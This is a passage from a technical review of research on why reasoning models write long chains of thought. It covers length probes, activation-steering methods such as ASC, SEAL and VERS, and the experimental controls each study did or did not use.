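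Contrary to the general pattern, steering the 14-billion-parameter model towards "harder" also shortened its traces. They were 19% shorter at a strength of 0.2, with almost no change in accuracy. On a code-generation benchmark, the same model wrote less when steered either way, so the link between steering direction and trace length does not hold for every model and task.

Shortening the traces did not always reduce accuracy. When the 7-billion-parameter model predicted the output of short programs, a strength of −0.05 reduced its tokens by 26% and left accuracy at 79%. Sheng and colleagues also shortened traces substantially on the easiest MATH-500 problems and on 100 general-knowledge questions without reducing accuracy. The smallest model's accuracy on the program-output task rose from 8.7% to 26.3% when it wrote less than half as much, which they attribute to fewer responses being cut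 off or departing from the instructions.

### The effect on the end-of-thinking token

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Negative steering raised the logit of the end-of-thinking token, and positive steering lowered it. The effect on this token was much larger than on randomly chosen tokens or on the token that ends the whole response. Steering therefore changes length at least partly by making the model more or less likely to stop thinking.

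Sheng and colleagues then tested whether changing that logit alone would be enough, multiplying it by 2 or by 0.8. Doubling it changed the trace length of four models by less than 4%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the trace shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the answer grew from 386 to 5,795 and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. Multiplying it by 0.8 made all five models write far longer traces and get almost nothing right. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the change in the logit results from planning rather than causing it.

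That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. Multiplication changes a large logit by much more than a small one, so it does not imitate the shift that steering produces. Adding a fixed amount at each step would have been a fairer comparison. Sheng and colleagues also report that steering changes the logits of words associated with rethinking, but the change for "Wait" was less than a millionth, which is too small to matter.

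### Does the direction encode length or difficulty?

The steering vector came from contrasting hard and easy problems, so it may encode how hard a problem seems. If so, adding it would make the model treat every problem as harder and therefore produce a longer trace. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), which fits a linear probe for difficulty, cites Sheng and colleagues' work when describing such a direction of perceived difficulty.

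Independent evidence shows that models encode difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted probes to 60 models to predict how difficult problems are. The rank correlation between predicted and rated difficulty reached 0.88 for competition mathematics problems rated by how well people did on them, but only 0.58 for elementary-school problems rated by the success rates of other language models.

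They also steered a small conventional model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along the direction their probe had learned from difficulty ratings alone. Pushing it towards "easy" made its responses shorter, as the difficulty explanation predicts. But without steering, the model often repeated itself until it reached the maximum length, so some of the shortening came from breaking those loops. That may also be why steering towards "easy" raised accuracy here but usually lowered it in the experiments by Sheng and colleagues.

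One test by Sheng and colleagues comes closer to separating difficulty from length. They took 100 everyday questions and made a second version of each using a known attack that makes reasoning models overthink but still answer correctly. The probe predicted longer traces for the second versions. The underlying questions were the same, so the probe was apparently responding to something other than their difficulty. But the attack changed the prompts, and a model might well treat an altered prompt as a bigger task.

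A direction that encodes perceived difficulty would not refute the internal account, because it fits both the internal and task accounts. To isolate verbosity, researchers have to keep the question fixed and vary only the length, for example by building the direction from verbose and concise traces for the same problems.

### Predicting how much of a response is left

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used stricter comparisons, but on conventional models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on up to seven datasets, including mathematics problems, factual questions and the simple task of counting to a given number. They fitted two linear probes to activations from all layers at once:

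- The prompt-end probe predicts the total length of the response before the model has written anything.
- The running probe predicts the number of tokens left at every point in the response.

The prompt-end probe beat the best constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On the datasets in ordinary language, its error was 57% to 88% of the constant guess's error.

A simple baseline counts down from the prompt-end prediction, subtracting one for each token written. The running probe was more accurate than this countdown by over one token in 13 of the 20 combinations and about equal in two. Activations in the middle of a response therefore often contain information about its length that was not available at the start or that the prompt-end probe missed.

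In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, the running probe's error fell mainly across the middle third of the layers and then levelled off. A probe on the lowest level, where each token's numbers do not yet reflect the text before it, did much worse, so the running probe depends on more than the identity of the current token.

### What share of the predictable variation the probe captures

The most informative comparison is for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school word problems. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten new responses to each test question and measured how far each one was from the median length of the other nine. The average distance, 34.8 tokens, estimates the error that would remain even if a predictor gave the typical length for every question. The constant guess has an error of 58.7 tokens, so the predictable part of that error is 58.7 − 34.8 = 23.9 tokens.

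| Predictor | Average error in tokens | Improvement on a constant guess | Share of the predictable 23.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 58.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Length and wording of the question | 50.5 | 8.2 | 34% |
| Prompt-end probe | 42.3 | 16.4 | 69% |
| Spread between runs | 34.8 | 23.9 | 100% |

The probe captures about two-thirds of what anyone could predict from the question. Half of what it captures is available from the visible text alone. The activations supply the other half, improving the prediction by a further 8.2 tokens.

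The share of predictable variation that the probe captures depends on the estimate of the spread. The estimate of 34.8 is too high because the median of nine responses is itself slightly off. Using the median of all ten gives 30.0, which is too low because each response helps set the median it is compared with. With 30.0 as the limit, the probe captures 57%, so the true share is probably between 57% and 69%.

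This is good evidence that activations contain information about length beyond the wording of the question, but not that the model has a tendency to verbosity, because the comparison doesn't control for difficulty. Some GSM8K problems take more steps to solve than others, and their solutions are longer. Word counts only roughly indicate the number of steps, but a model that has read the problem may represent that number fairly well, which could account for all of the extra 8.2 tokens. Adding the number of steps in GSM8K's reference solutions to the visible features would test this.

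### Moving a probe to another dataset

If a probe has found a general signal for length, it should work on questions unlike those it was trained on. To test this, Merzouk and colleagues trained running probes on one dataset and applied them to others. A probe passed if it beat the best constant guess for the new dataset, which is a strict standard because that guess uses the new dataset's own median.

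Probes trained on ordinary-language questions passed in 29 of 44 cases, but those trained on counting tasks passed in only 2 of 28, both times on another counting task. On counting tasks, the number in the prompt fixes the length of the response, so a probe can predict the length from any trace of that number in the activations. Good accuracy on one narrow dataset is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found a general signal.

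The signal may still be present despite these failures, because the test measures error in tokens. A probe that ranks the responses in a new dataset correctly by length but overestimates every length by 200 tokens would fail the test, even though its direction contains useful information. Rank correlations would distinguish a wrong scale from a wrong direction.

### The jump at "Wait"

Unlike a countdown, the running probe's prediction can rise as the response continues. Merzouk and colleagues looked for rises at the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model starts to recheck what it has written. The word appeared 55 times in 1,287 responses by Qwen3-4B to GSM8K questions. The predicted remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at those points, but fell by 0.7 at comparable points in other responses.

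In one response, the probe's prediction rose from 71 tokens to 277 at "Wait", when about 800 tokens were left. The increase reflected that the response would continue, but the prediction was still far too low. All 55 cases came from the half of the responses where the probe's predictions were worst.

The probe's prediction may jump at "Wait" because the model revises an internal estimate of the remaining work when it finds a mistake. A simpler explanation, which Merzouk and colleagues point out, is that the probe has learned to add tokens whenever it detects "Wait", because a lot more text usually follows that word in the training data. Comparing different uses of "Wait" would help decide between the two. If the jump is larger when the model goes on to redo the problem than when it makes a quick check, the probe must be using more than the word itself.

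### Steering from 155 to 283 tokens

Merzouk and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B along the running probe's direction on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. This direction came from length itself, unlike the vector used by Sheng and colleagues. At layer 24, average response length rose steadily with steering strength, from 155 tokens at −8 to 227 without steering and 283 at +8. The steered text remained fairly natural by the standards of the unsteered model, and no more than 2.1% of responses reached the token limit.

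The same method worked badly at the other two layers Merzouk and colleagues tried. At layer 8, a strength of +4 shortened the responses by 17% when it should have lengthened them. At layer 16, the same strength made 67% of the responses reach the limit. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing these results. All 18 steered conditions differed from the unsteered one with high statistical significance, including those where length moved the wrong way, so significance alone is not evidence that the direction controls length.

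The steering experiment did not measure whether the steered responses were correct, so a response of 155 tokens may be concise or may have skipped a step. It also did not include steering with random vectors of the same size. Opposite strengths had opposite effects at layer 24, which suggests that the direction matters, but other vectors might have the same effects.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to long reasoning traces. The three main models are trained to follow instructions but not to write a separate trace, and they have only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study limited responses to 1,024 tokens and discarded unfinished ones. That removed less than 0.5% of Llama's responses on GSM8K, but about 15% on MATH and 31% to 38% on a dataset of long reasoning problems. The discarded responses are the longest ones, which are the most important for explaining verbosity.

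### Progress through a reasoning trace

Two studies probed reasoning models directly, but for relative progress, the fraction of the trace the model has already written. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) fitted a linear formula to the final-layer activations of two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each combination of model and dataset, they used 30 mathematics problems with five responses each. The formula predicted progress about as well as a small neural network.

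This measure is hard to interpret because a token's position is already a good guide to progress. If most traces are around 4,000 tokens long, token 400 is probably about 10% of the way through. A probe could therefore estimate progress from position and typical length, without using any information about how close the model is to a solution.

Results in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2026) fit this explanation. The researchers divided each trace into ten equal parts and trained probes to identify which part a token came from. The best probes for three small reasoning models were right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which they excluded from training, the best accuracy fell to between 14% and 25%. A probe that relied on position and typical length would fail this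 way because it would predict too early that a long trace was nearly over. The researchers caution that their probes may partly reflect position and expected length.

Adding activations from the end of the question did not consistently improve these probes. If a model fixed its trace length at the start, those activations should contain that length and make progress easier to calculate. But activations at later tokens may already contain it too, so this result is only weak evidence that the length isn't fixed at the start.

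Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained models to write a progress estimate into the trace at intervals. On mathematics problems, the best version, based on Qwen3-4B, was off by an average of 16 percentage points, less than estimates from position alone. Models can therefore learn to use the content of their reasoning to judge progress, but the result does not show that they did so before the extra training.

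Eisenstadt and colleagues then added their progress vector during generation to make the activations resemble those from later in the trace. On MATH-500 with a limit of 512 tokens, the larger model solved 100 problems instead of 36. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it solved only 284 instead of 278, and the smaller model's score fell from 112 to 102. The vector therefore helped mostly by letting the model finish before a tight limit. Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the vector is an active control signal in the model's computation.

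Their method gives a reason to doubt this. They added the vector after the last attention layer, where almost no processing remains before the activations become token scores. Adding a constant vector there is nearly the same as giving each token's score a fixed bonus or penalty. If the vector favors the end-of-thinking token or phrases that introduce an answer, traces will get shorter whether or not the model uses an estimate of its progress.

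### Correcting activation paths for length

Trace length can mislead researchers even when they are trying to predict something else. As a model writes, its activations at a given layer form a path with one point per token. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) asked in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* whether the shape of this path changes on harder problems. Their main measure was directness, the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the path's total length.

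Longer paths are less direct simply because they have more steps. After *N* random steps of equal size, the typical distance from the start is proportional to √*N* while the length of the path is proportional to *N*, so directness is about 1/√*N*. A random path has a directness of about 0.1 after 100 steps and about 0.01 after 10,000. Since hard problems produce longer traces, their paths will look less direct even if the computation is otherwise the same.

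To remove this effect, Gjølbye and colleagues predicted directness from the logarithm of trace length and kept only the part that length did not explain. They then correlated this remainder with difficulty, which they estimated from the success rates of 32 models. Six reasoning models and the conventional models they were matched with worked on 500 problems in each of three areas. The table shows median correlations between directness and difficulty after the correction:

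| Problems | Reasoning models | Conventional models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logical satisfiability | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Before correcting for length, the median for reasoning models on programming problems was −0.73. The correction reversed the sign, so harder problems had paths that were more direct than expected for their length. The size of the effect depends on which of the four forms of the correction is used, and some gave less stable results, but the gap between reasoning and conventional models on programming remained under all of them.

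This is some evidence that reasoning models do something different on hard programming problems, rather than continuing the same process for longer. But it is a correlation, and in the other two areas the effect is small or not specific to reasoning models.

In the same study, probes of activations at the end of a programming question predicted its difficulty about equally well in reasoning models and their conventional counterparts. Reasoning models write far more, so a readable estimate of difficulty does not by itself produce long traces. The difference more likely comes from what training has taught the model to do with that estimate, which a probe for difficulty would not detect.

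### Controls for probes and steering vectors

A probe that accurately predicts trace length may be detecting the format of the task, because mathematics, programming and factual questions differ in both format and typical trace length. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes this error in a probe that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with 100% accuracy. Differences in task format explained all of that accuracy, and the model's reasoning did not vary between the three types.

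A convincing study of length would need several controls. Neither of the two main studies has all of them:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Length and wording of the question | The probe detects the kind of question | Merzouk and colleagues, on one dataset |
| Difficulty or number of solution steps | The probe detects the work required | Neither |
| Repeated runs of each question | Chance variation hides how good the probe is | Merzouk and colleagues, on one dataset |
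| Shuffled lengths in training | The probe is flexible enough to fit anything | Merzouk and colleagues, on one dataset |
| Steering with other vectors of equal size | Any disturbance would change length | Neither |
| Accuracy under steering | Shorter responses omit necessary work | Sheng and colleagues |

As a control, Merzouk and colleagues trained running probes on the same activations paired with shuffled lengths. Those probes had errors of 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, little better than the 70.2 from always guessing the same number. The probe trained on the correct lengths had an error of 34.5.

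The control for difficulty matters most in the dispute over verbosity, and the five levels of MATH are too coarse to provide it.

Steering experiments need random vectors as a control because even a random vector can change a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers the kinds of events that a model writes about, a random vector reduced the share of social events by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The intended vector had a much larger effect, but comparing it only with unsteered text would have given an inaccurate estimate of that effect.

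A random vector may also be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a vector for a chosen task with other vectors of the same size. In a Llama model, the chosen vector had an effect of 0.82 and the others had at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the chosen vector had an effect of 0.54, a random one 0.18, and three vectors with a meaningful structure between 0.61 and 0.67. With only the random control, the Qwen effect would have looked specific to the chosen vector when it was not. Since most of the evidence from Sheng and colleagues comes from models built on Qwen, their vector should also be compared with meaningful vectors of the same size, such as one that separates algebra from geometry problems of equal difficulty.

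*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds a third kind of comparison, using control vectors that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real steering vector does. The steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while the controls stayed near zero. For trace length, the same comparison would show whether a vector shortens reasoning specifically or just disrupts the model until it stops.

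### Information that is present and information the model uses

Even if a direction passed all these tests, both as a probe and as a steering vector, the model might not rely on it when running without steering. Steering can affect the output by a route that the model does not normally use. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for this reason.

The missing experiment would test whether the model uses its own natural variation along the direction to set trace length. Researchers could fix the value along the direction at its average for every question and let the model write. If the model relies on that signal, its traces should become more similar in length, longer for easy questions and shorter for hard ones. Researchers could also copy the value from a question with a long trace into the run for a question with a short one. If the second trace grows while other features of the response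 stay the same, the model uses the signal to set length. If nothing changes, the signal is only a by-product of reading the question.

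## Shortening traces by steering activations

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) build a steering vector by comparing verbose and concise traces for the same problems, which keeps differences in difficulty out of the vector. They report that their method, Activation-Steered Compression (ASC), shortens traces by up to 67.43% while maintaining accuracy. Such a result would support the internal account.

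### From 50 pairs of traces to one vector

ASC builds its vector in four steps:

1. The reasoning model writes a trace in its usual way for each of 50 questions, drawn from MATH-500 or GSM8K.
2. GPT-4o writes a concise trace for each question, using formulas and as little English as possible. In one example pair, the two traces have 603 and 251 tokens.
3. The reasoning model reads each question followed by one of its two traces. Software records the activations *h* at one chosen layer, at the last token.
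4. The vector is the average difference between the concise and verbose activations.

With *q* for a question, *s* for its short trace and *l* for its long one, the formula is

*v = (1/50) Σ [h(q, s) − h(q, l)]*

When the model answers a new question, software adds the vector at the same layer for every token the model writes, changing *h* to *h + γv*. Azizi and colleagues chose the layer by trial, using layer 21 in two smaller models and layer 57 in QwQ-32B, with strengths *γ* between 0.275 and 0.50.

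### Limiting the strength

A steering vector that is too strong makes the output incoherent, so Azizi and colleagues limit how much steering may change the model's probabilities for the next token. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of *p* ln(*p/p′*) over all possible next tokens, where *p* is a token's probability without steering and *p′* is its probability with steering. The divergence is zero when steering changes none of the probabilities, and they set its limit, *ε*, to 0.001.

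Two constants describe how the model responds. The first, *a*, is the rate at which the logits start to change as the activations move along *v*. The second, *L*, limits how quickly that rate can itself change. At strength *γ* the logits therefore move by at most *aγ + ½Lγ²*. The KL divergence is never more than a quarter of the square of that distance, so

*KL ≤ ¼a²γ² + ¼aLγ³ + (1/16)L²γ⁴*

ASC drops the last term, finds the largest *γ* that keeps the rest within *ε*, and reduces it slightly to make up for the dropped term:

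*x³ + x² = 4εL²/a⁴*

*γ = (1 − x/4) × (a/L) × x*

With the invented constants *a* = 0.1 and *L* = 0.05, the right-hand side of the first equation is 4 × 0.001 × 0.0025 / 0.0001 = 0.1, which gives *x* ≈ 0.28. The strength before the reduction is 2 × 0.28 = 0.56, and the final strength is about 0.52. Putting 0.52 into the full bound gives 0.00086, which is within the limit.

This guarantee is limited. Azizi and colleagues estimate *a* as the median over 50 recorded activations, so about half of them respond more strongly than the rule assumes. The bound also covers steering at only one token, but altered activations at earlier tokens affect later ones too.

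The length of a trace can also change a lot even when the divergence is small. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending its trace at each step, and steering raises that to 3 in 1,000. The divergence is about 0.0009, still within the limit, but the average trace falls from 1,000 tokens to 333. The rule keeps each token plausible but does not ensure that the model finishes the necessary work before it stops.

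### Results for three models

| Model | Dataset | Tokens, unsteered | Tokens, short-draft prompt | Tokens, ASC | Reduction with ASC | Accuracy, unsteered and ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 3,984 | 1,852 | 1,543 | 61.3% | 88.8%, 89.0% |
| | GSM8K | 1,080 | 550 | 536 | 50.4% | 88.6%, 88.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 3,554 | 3,028 | 2,353 | 33.8% | 89.2%, 89.2% |
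| | GSM8K | 2,610 | 914 | 850 | 67.4% | 89.1%, 89.3% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 4,508 | 3,400 | 2,222 | 50.7% | 93.8%, 94.2% |
| | GSM8K | 1,530 | 1,116 | 830 | 45.8% | 96.5%, 96.4% |

The short-draft prompt tells the model to use at most five words for each step. Steering's largest reduction in tokens is 67.4%, but this prompt alone achieves 65% in the same setting, so steering adds little there. Steering has a clearer advantage with QwQ-32B on MATH-500, where the model uses 35% fewer tokens with steering than with the prompt.

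Accuracy never falls by more than 0.1 points, but the preprint gives no margins of error. With 500 questions, a real loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed. Steering may also cause gains and losses that cancel out. Azizi and colleagues found that some of the longest unsteered responses exceeded their token budget. If steering lets those runs finish, the extra correct answers could offset errors caused by removing steps from other responses.

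Some of the preprint's claims don't match its table. The text gives a 61.2% reduction for the Llama model, but in the table that figure is for the Qwen model on MATH-500. The text also reports a 2.73-fold speed-up on MATH-500 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The Llama model is the only one of that size, and it would be only about 1.5 times as fast if it wrote 34% fewer tokens. The speed-up fits the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model much better.

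Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) changed the method in the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*. They use 100 pairs instead of 50, and train the vector to favour the concise traces over the verbose ones, with an adjustment for length, rather than simply averaging the differences. They limit the KL divergence during this training instead of using a formula to set the strength afterwards. They report traces up to 69.4% shorter with accuracy maintained, on five benchmarks that include programming, for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two versions therefore reach similar headline figures by different procedures, and the formulas above describe only the earlier one.

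### What GPT-4o contributes to the vector

In the 2025 experiments, the reasoning model wrote all the verbose traces and GPT-4o wrote all the concise ones. The two sets therefore differ in source, layout, notation and amount of English as well as length, and any of these differences can affect the average. Azizi and colleagues show that the activations for the two sets form separate clusters and take this as evidence that verbosity is a dimension of the model's behaviour. But the activations for traces from two models that write differently would probably form separate clusters even if the traces were equally long.

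The steered traces suggest that the vector does more than imitate GPT-4o's style. In one example, QwQ-32B had to find two consecutive even numbers whose product is 288. Steering shortened its response from 1,761 tokens to 788, mainly because the model checked its answer fewer times. GPT-4o had been instructed to use less English, but the steered model still wrote ordinary English sentences. It also still paused to check its work and try a second method.

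GPT-4o could also write a verbose solution to each question, which would help separate authorship from length. The difference between its verbose and concise traces would give a length vector with the author unchanged, and the difference between its verbose traces and the reasoning model's would give a vector that mainly reflects authorship. If the authorship vector shortened traces about as well as the length vector, it would be wrong to call ASC's vector a verbosity direction. This matters for the claim that verbosity exists inside the model as a single adjustable quantity, though hardly for a developer who only wants shorter output.

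### Directions based on types of thought

ASC treats verbosity as a style of the whole trace, while an earlier method, SEAL, treats it as too much of certain kinds of thought. SEAL sorts the paragraphs of a trace into execution (carrying out the next step), reflection (checking earlier steps) and transition (changing approach). It steers the model at paragraph breaks by adding a vector that points from reflection and transition towards execution.

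In the tests by Azizi and colleagues, SEAL shortened the Qwen model's traces on MATH-500 by 33%, about half as much as ASC, with slightly higher accuracy. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found a smaller effect with Qwen3-1.7B on 400 other questions from the same source. With SEAL at its default strength, the model used 16.4% fewer tokens and accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

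Manifold Steering also starts from a reflection direction *r*, but removes what it treats as noise before steering. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but most of their variation usually lies in a subspace with far fewer. The method projects *r* onto such a subspace. If the columns of a matrix *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the new vector is *UUᵀr*. If random noise is spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions and the subspace has ten, projection leaves 1/400 of the noise's squared length, or 5% of its length.

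Manifold Steering assumes that excess reflection lies almost entirely within the directions in which activations vary most. That assumption could fail if the signal is real but small. Vitenko used SEAL to represent this family of methods and did not test Manifold Steering, so his results don't show whether its projection helps.

### Steering towards the end

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, built a direction from the point at which a model is ready to answer. They asked versions of Llama 3.1 8B to number their steps and to put a marker before the final answer. For each question, they took the activations just before the answer marker and subtracted those just before each numbered step:

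*s = average over steps k of [h(before the answer) − h(before step k)]*

Adding *s* pushes the model towards the state in which it usually answers, and subtracting it pushes the model away. On this view, a verbose model is slow to reach the end of its reasoning. Sun and colleagues could shorten or lengthen the reasoning with steering strengths up to 0.4, while accuracy changed by only about one percentage point.

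Part of this vector probably reflects format. A linear probe on the reasoning model's lowest layer distinguished the position before the answer marker from the positions before numbered steps with over 99% accuracy, and activations at that layer contain little more than the identity of the current token. A vector built from the same positions could therefore work partly by making the answer marker more likely.

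The same study shows that an early signal of termination does not make a model's traces short. The reasoning model separated this position at lower layers than the conventional version did, but it wrote more steps per question, an average of 6.9 compared with 4.5.

### Editing a description of the activations

Vitenko's method, VERS, uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together. One model describes an activation vector in words, and the other turns a description back into an activation vector. A researcher can therefore specify a change to the activations by editing the description, without collecting long and short traces.

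Vitenko trained this pair on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B and took 35 paragraph breaks from one trace. Each came just before a paragraph that began with a word of doubt, such as "Wait" or "But". The last part of each description predicted what the model would write next. He replaced that prediction with a statement that the model would continue the derivation, and converted both the original description *e* and the edited one *e′* back into activations:

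*δ = R(e′) − R(e)*

*R* is the model that turns text into activations. VERS scales each of the 35 differences to length 1, averages them and scales the average to length 1 to get the direction *N*. At every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, it changes the activation vector *h* to *h + α‖h‖N*, where *‖h‖* is the length of *h*. With *α* = 1, the added vector is as long as *h*. VERS therefore assumes that verbosity is a tendency to start checking where the model could have continued.

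Vitenko ran each question four or eight times, and the results depend strongly on difficulty:

| Questions | Unsteered accuracy | Tokens saved by VERS | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved by a prompt to be concise | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.8 points | 34.9% | −0.1 points |
| MATH-500 | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.1 points | 23.9% | −1.8 points |
| Competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 points | – | – |

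On MATH-500, VERS did not change accuracy on the easiest of the five levels, but it lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on the hardest, where it also saved the smallest share of tokens. The internal account explains the results on easy problems well, because the model didn't need the tokens that steering removed. The results on hard problems fit the task account better, although steering may also have damaged the reasoning in ways unrelated to length.

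Random vectors of the same size did not shorten traces, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. Vitenko also built an ordinary difference vector by comparing the model's activations before paragraphs that began with "Wait" with its activations before other paragraphs. When he applied each vector at full strength to 150 questions, both removed about 90% of the paragraphs that began by expressing doubt. VERS shortened the median trace by 55%, but the ordinary vector shortened it by only 27%. Expressions of doubt therefore cannot be the only reason these traces are long.

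It is less certain that VERS works because of the descriptions. On reasoning traces, the autoencoder recovered only about 30% of the variation in the activations. Vitenko did not test whether hand-written sentences about checking and continuing would give an equally good vector without any description of the model's state.

VERS also works in larger models from the same family. Vitenko transferred the direction to each larger model using a linear map fitted from the small model's activations to the larger model's. With the strength tuned for each model, the direction cut token use by 30% to 35% on 400 mathematics questions, even in a model with 235 billion parameters. The larger models lost 3.2 to 5.6 points on the competition problems, so greater ability did not reliably prevent the loss.

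### Useful checks and needless ones

An ideal steering vector would remove only the checks that change nothing. To see how common those are, Vitenko split 1,000 traces from Qwen3-1.7B into 43,539 episodes of doubt and had the model answer before and after each one. The answer was right both times in 41.4% of the episodes and wrong both times in 55.6%. The check turned a wrong answer into a right one in only 1.8%.

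He then built one vector from the needless checks and another from the useful ones. The two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. Steering with the vector from needless checks reduced accuracy about as much as steering with the original vector. A fixed direction of this kind reduces checking in general, whatever data it is built from.

The activations contain some information about which checks will help. A probe that predicted whether a useful check was about to start scored 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vitenko used the probe to switch steering off wherever it predicted a useful check. Accuracy was no better than when he switched steering off equally often at random places, and the savings fell from 29.5% to 20.1%.

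This is largely because useful checks are rare. They follow only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks, while the probe was set to respond at the highest-scoring 10%. On unsteered traces it caught 37% of the useful checks, so only about one in 50 of its responses was correct, and most protected checks that did nothing.

Steering still did better than stopping. On 387 questions, Vitenko let the model reason until it had given the same answer four times in a row, then continued from that point in several ways. Closing the trace immediately gave 49.4% accuracy. Normal reasoning gave 53.2% and used another 2,388 tokens on average, while steered reasoning gave 53.0% with 588. The margin of error is about three points, so steering may have slightly reduced accuracy. But on these mostly elementary-school questions, three-quarters of the later reasoning seems to have been unnecessary.

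### Steering towards longer traces

If a vector controls how much a model reasons, using it to lengthen reasoning should help on problems where the model stops too early. Vitenko reversed his steering direction to lengthen responses to 400 questions, of which the unsteered model got 54% right. At a strength of 0.25, the responses were 35% longer and contained almost twice as many paragraphs of doubt, but accuracy did not improve. At full strength, they were more than three times as long, and accuracy fell by five points. The model's failures on these questions were therefore not due to too little checking of this kind.

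Sun and colleagues got small gains by steering away from termination. On GSM8K, steering on every question raised accuracy by about 0.4 points, while steering only when a classifier predicted a wrong answer raised it by 0.8 points, or about ten more correct answers out of 1,319. A vector derived from GSM8K also raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 38.2%. These experiments used a conventional model, which writes far less than a reasoning model, so extra steps can help it more.

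Vitenko also tried to create doubt directly by editing the descriptions to predict "Wait, let me double-check that." The resulting vector made responses somewhat longer but did not clearly increase the number of doubting paragraphs. The vector was almost perpendicular to the shortening vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.022. If checking more and checking less were opposite directions, the similarity would be close to −1. The choice of locations may partly explain these results, because the model was already about to express doubt at all 35.

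### Loops, empty answers and unfinished runs

Steering too hard can lengthen output rather than shorten it. Sun and colleagues found that from a strength of about 0.8, the model began to repeat the same steps without making progress. When Vitenko raised the strength from 1.5 to 2 in the 235-billion-parameter model, 39% of its runs on competition problems reached the token limit. Qwen3-1.7B also switched to Chinese in 37% of its steered runs on those problems. Vitenko counted only English words of doubt, so the count can fall even when the model is still checking its work in Chinese.

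Dropping unfinished runs can make a failed intervention look successful. In an invented example, ten runs have lengths of 200, 250, 300, 350, 400, 450, 500, 900, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, with a median of 425. Steering makes the three longest loop until they reach a limit of 2,048 tokens and leaves the other seven unchanged. If researchers drop the unfinished runs, the median falls 18% to 350, even though no run got shorter and the average length of all ten rose from 545 tokens to 859.

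Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, met this problem when they steered four conventional models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They excluded unfinished and repetitive runs from their median but reported the failure rate beside it. Steering reduced accuracy by an average of 8 points at strengths where few runs failed and 53 points at strengths close to collapse, so an estimate made too close to collapse mostly measures the collapse.

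When Bhandari and Wade steered towards longer responses, length rose gradually until runs began to hit the limit. Steering towards shorter responses cut length by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model. With slightly stronger steering, the models stopped at once and gave empty answers. The range of steering strengths that caused no failures was also narrow for some models. Mistral's ran from −4 to +4, while Gemma's ran from −200 to +200.

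That is far less shortening than ASC or VERS achieved, probably because these conventional models' responses had little excess text to cut. Qwen's typical response was about 200 tokens long, compared with 1,000 or more for a reasoning model on similar problems. Each length measurement used only about ten prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Steering a quantized model

Developers often quantize models, storing their weights with fewer bits to save memory. This rounding could disturb a steering vector, so Bhandari and Wade built separate vectors for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model. Cosine similarity with the 16-bit vectors was at least 0.989 for the 8-bit vectors and at least 0.945 for the 4-bit ones. Steering changed trace length in much the same way in all three versions, and collapse began at similar strengths.

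Quantization itself caused the loss of accuracy. Without any steering, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.5% to 36.5% at 4 bits, while the other three models lost 2 to 5 points. Someone comparing a steered 4-bit Mistral with the original 16-bit model could therefore blame steering for errors that quantization caused. Bhandari and Wade did not measure accuracy when shortening responses, so how shortening affects a quantized model's accuracy remains unknown.

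### Sparse autoencoders and words that look like reasoning

A sparse autoencoder is another way to find a direction without writing pairs of traces. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers usually name a feature after the text on which it is most active, and they can steer by strengthening or weakening it. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), this kind of steering is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

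Feature names are a particular problem for reasoning. A feature that is active at "Wait" and "Let me check" might represent the decision to reconsider an answer, or only detect those words. In either case, strengthening it would produce more of those phrases and probably a longer trace. Longer output is therefore weak evidence that the feature represents reasoning.

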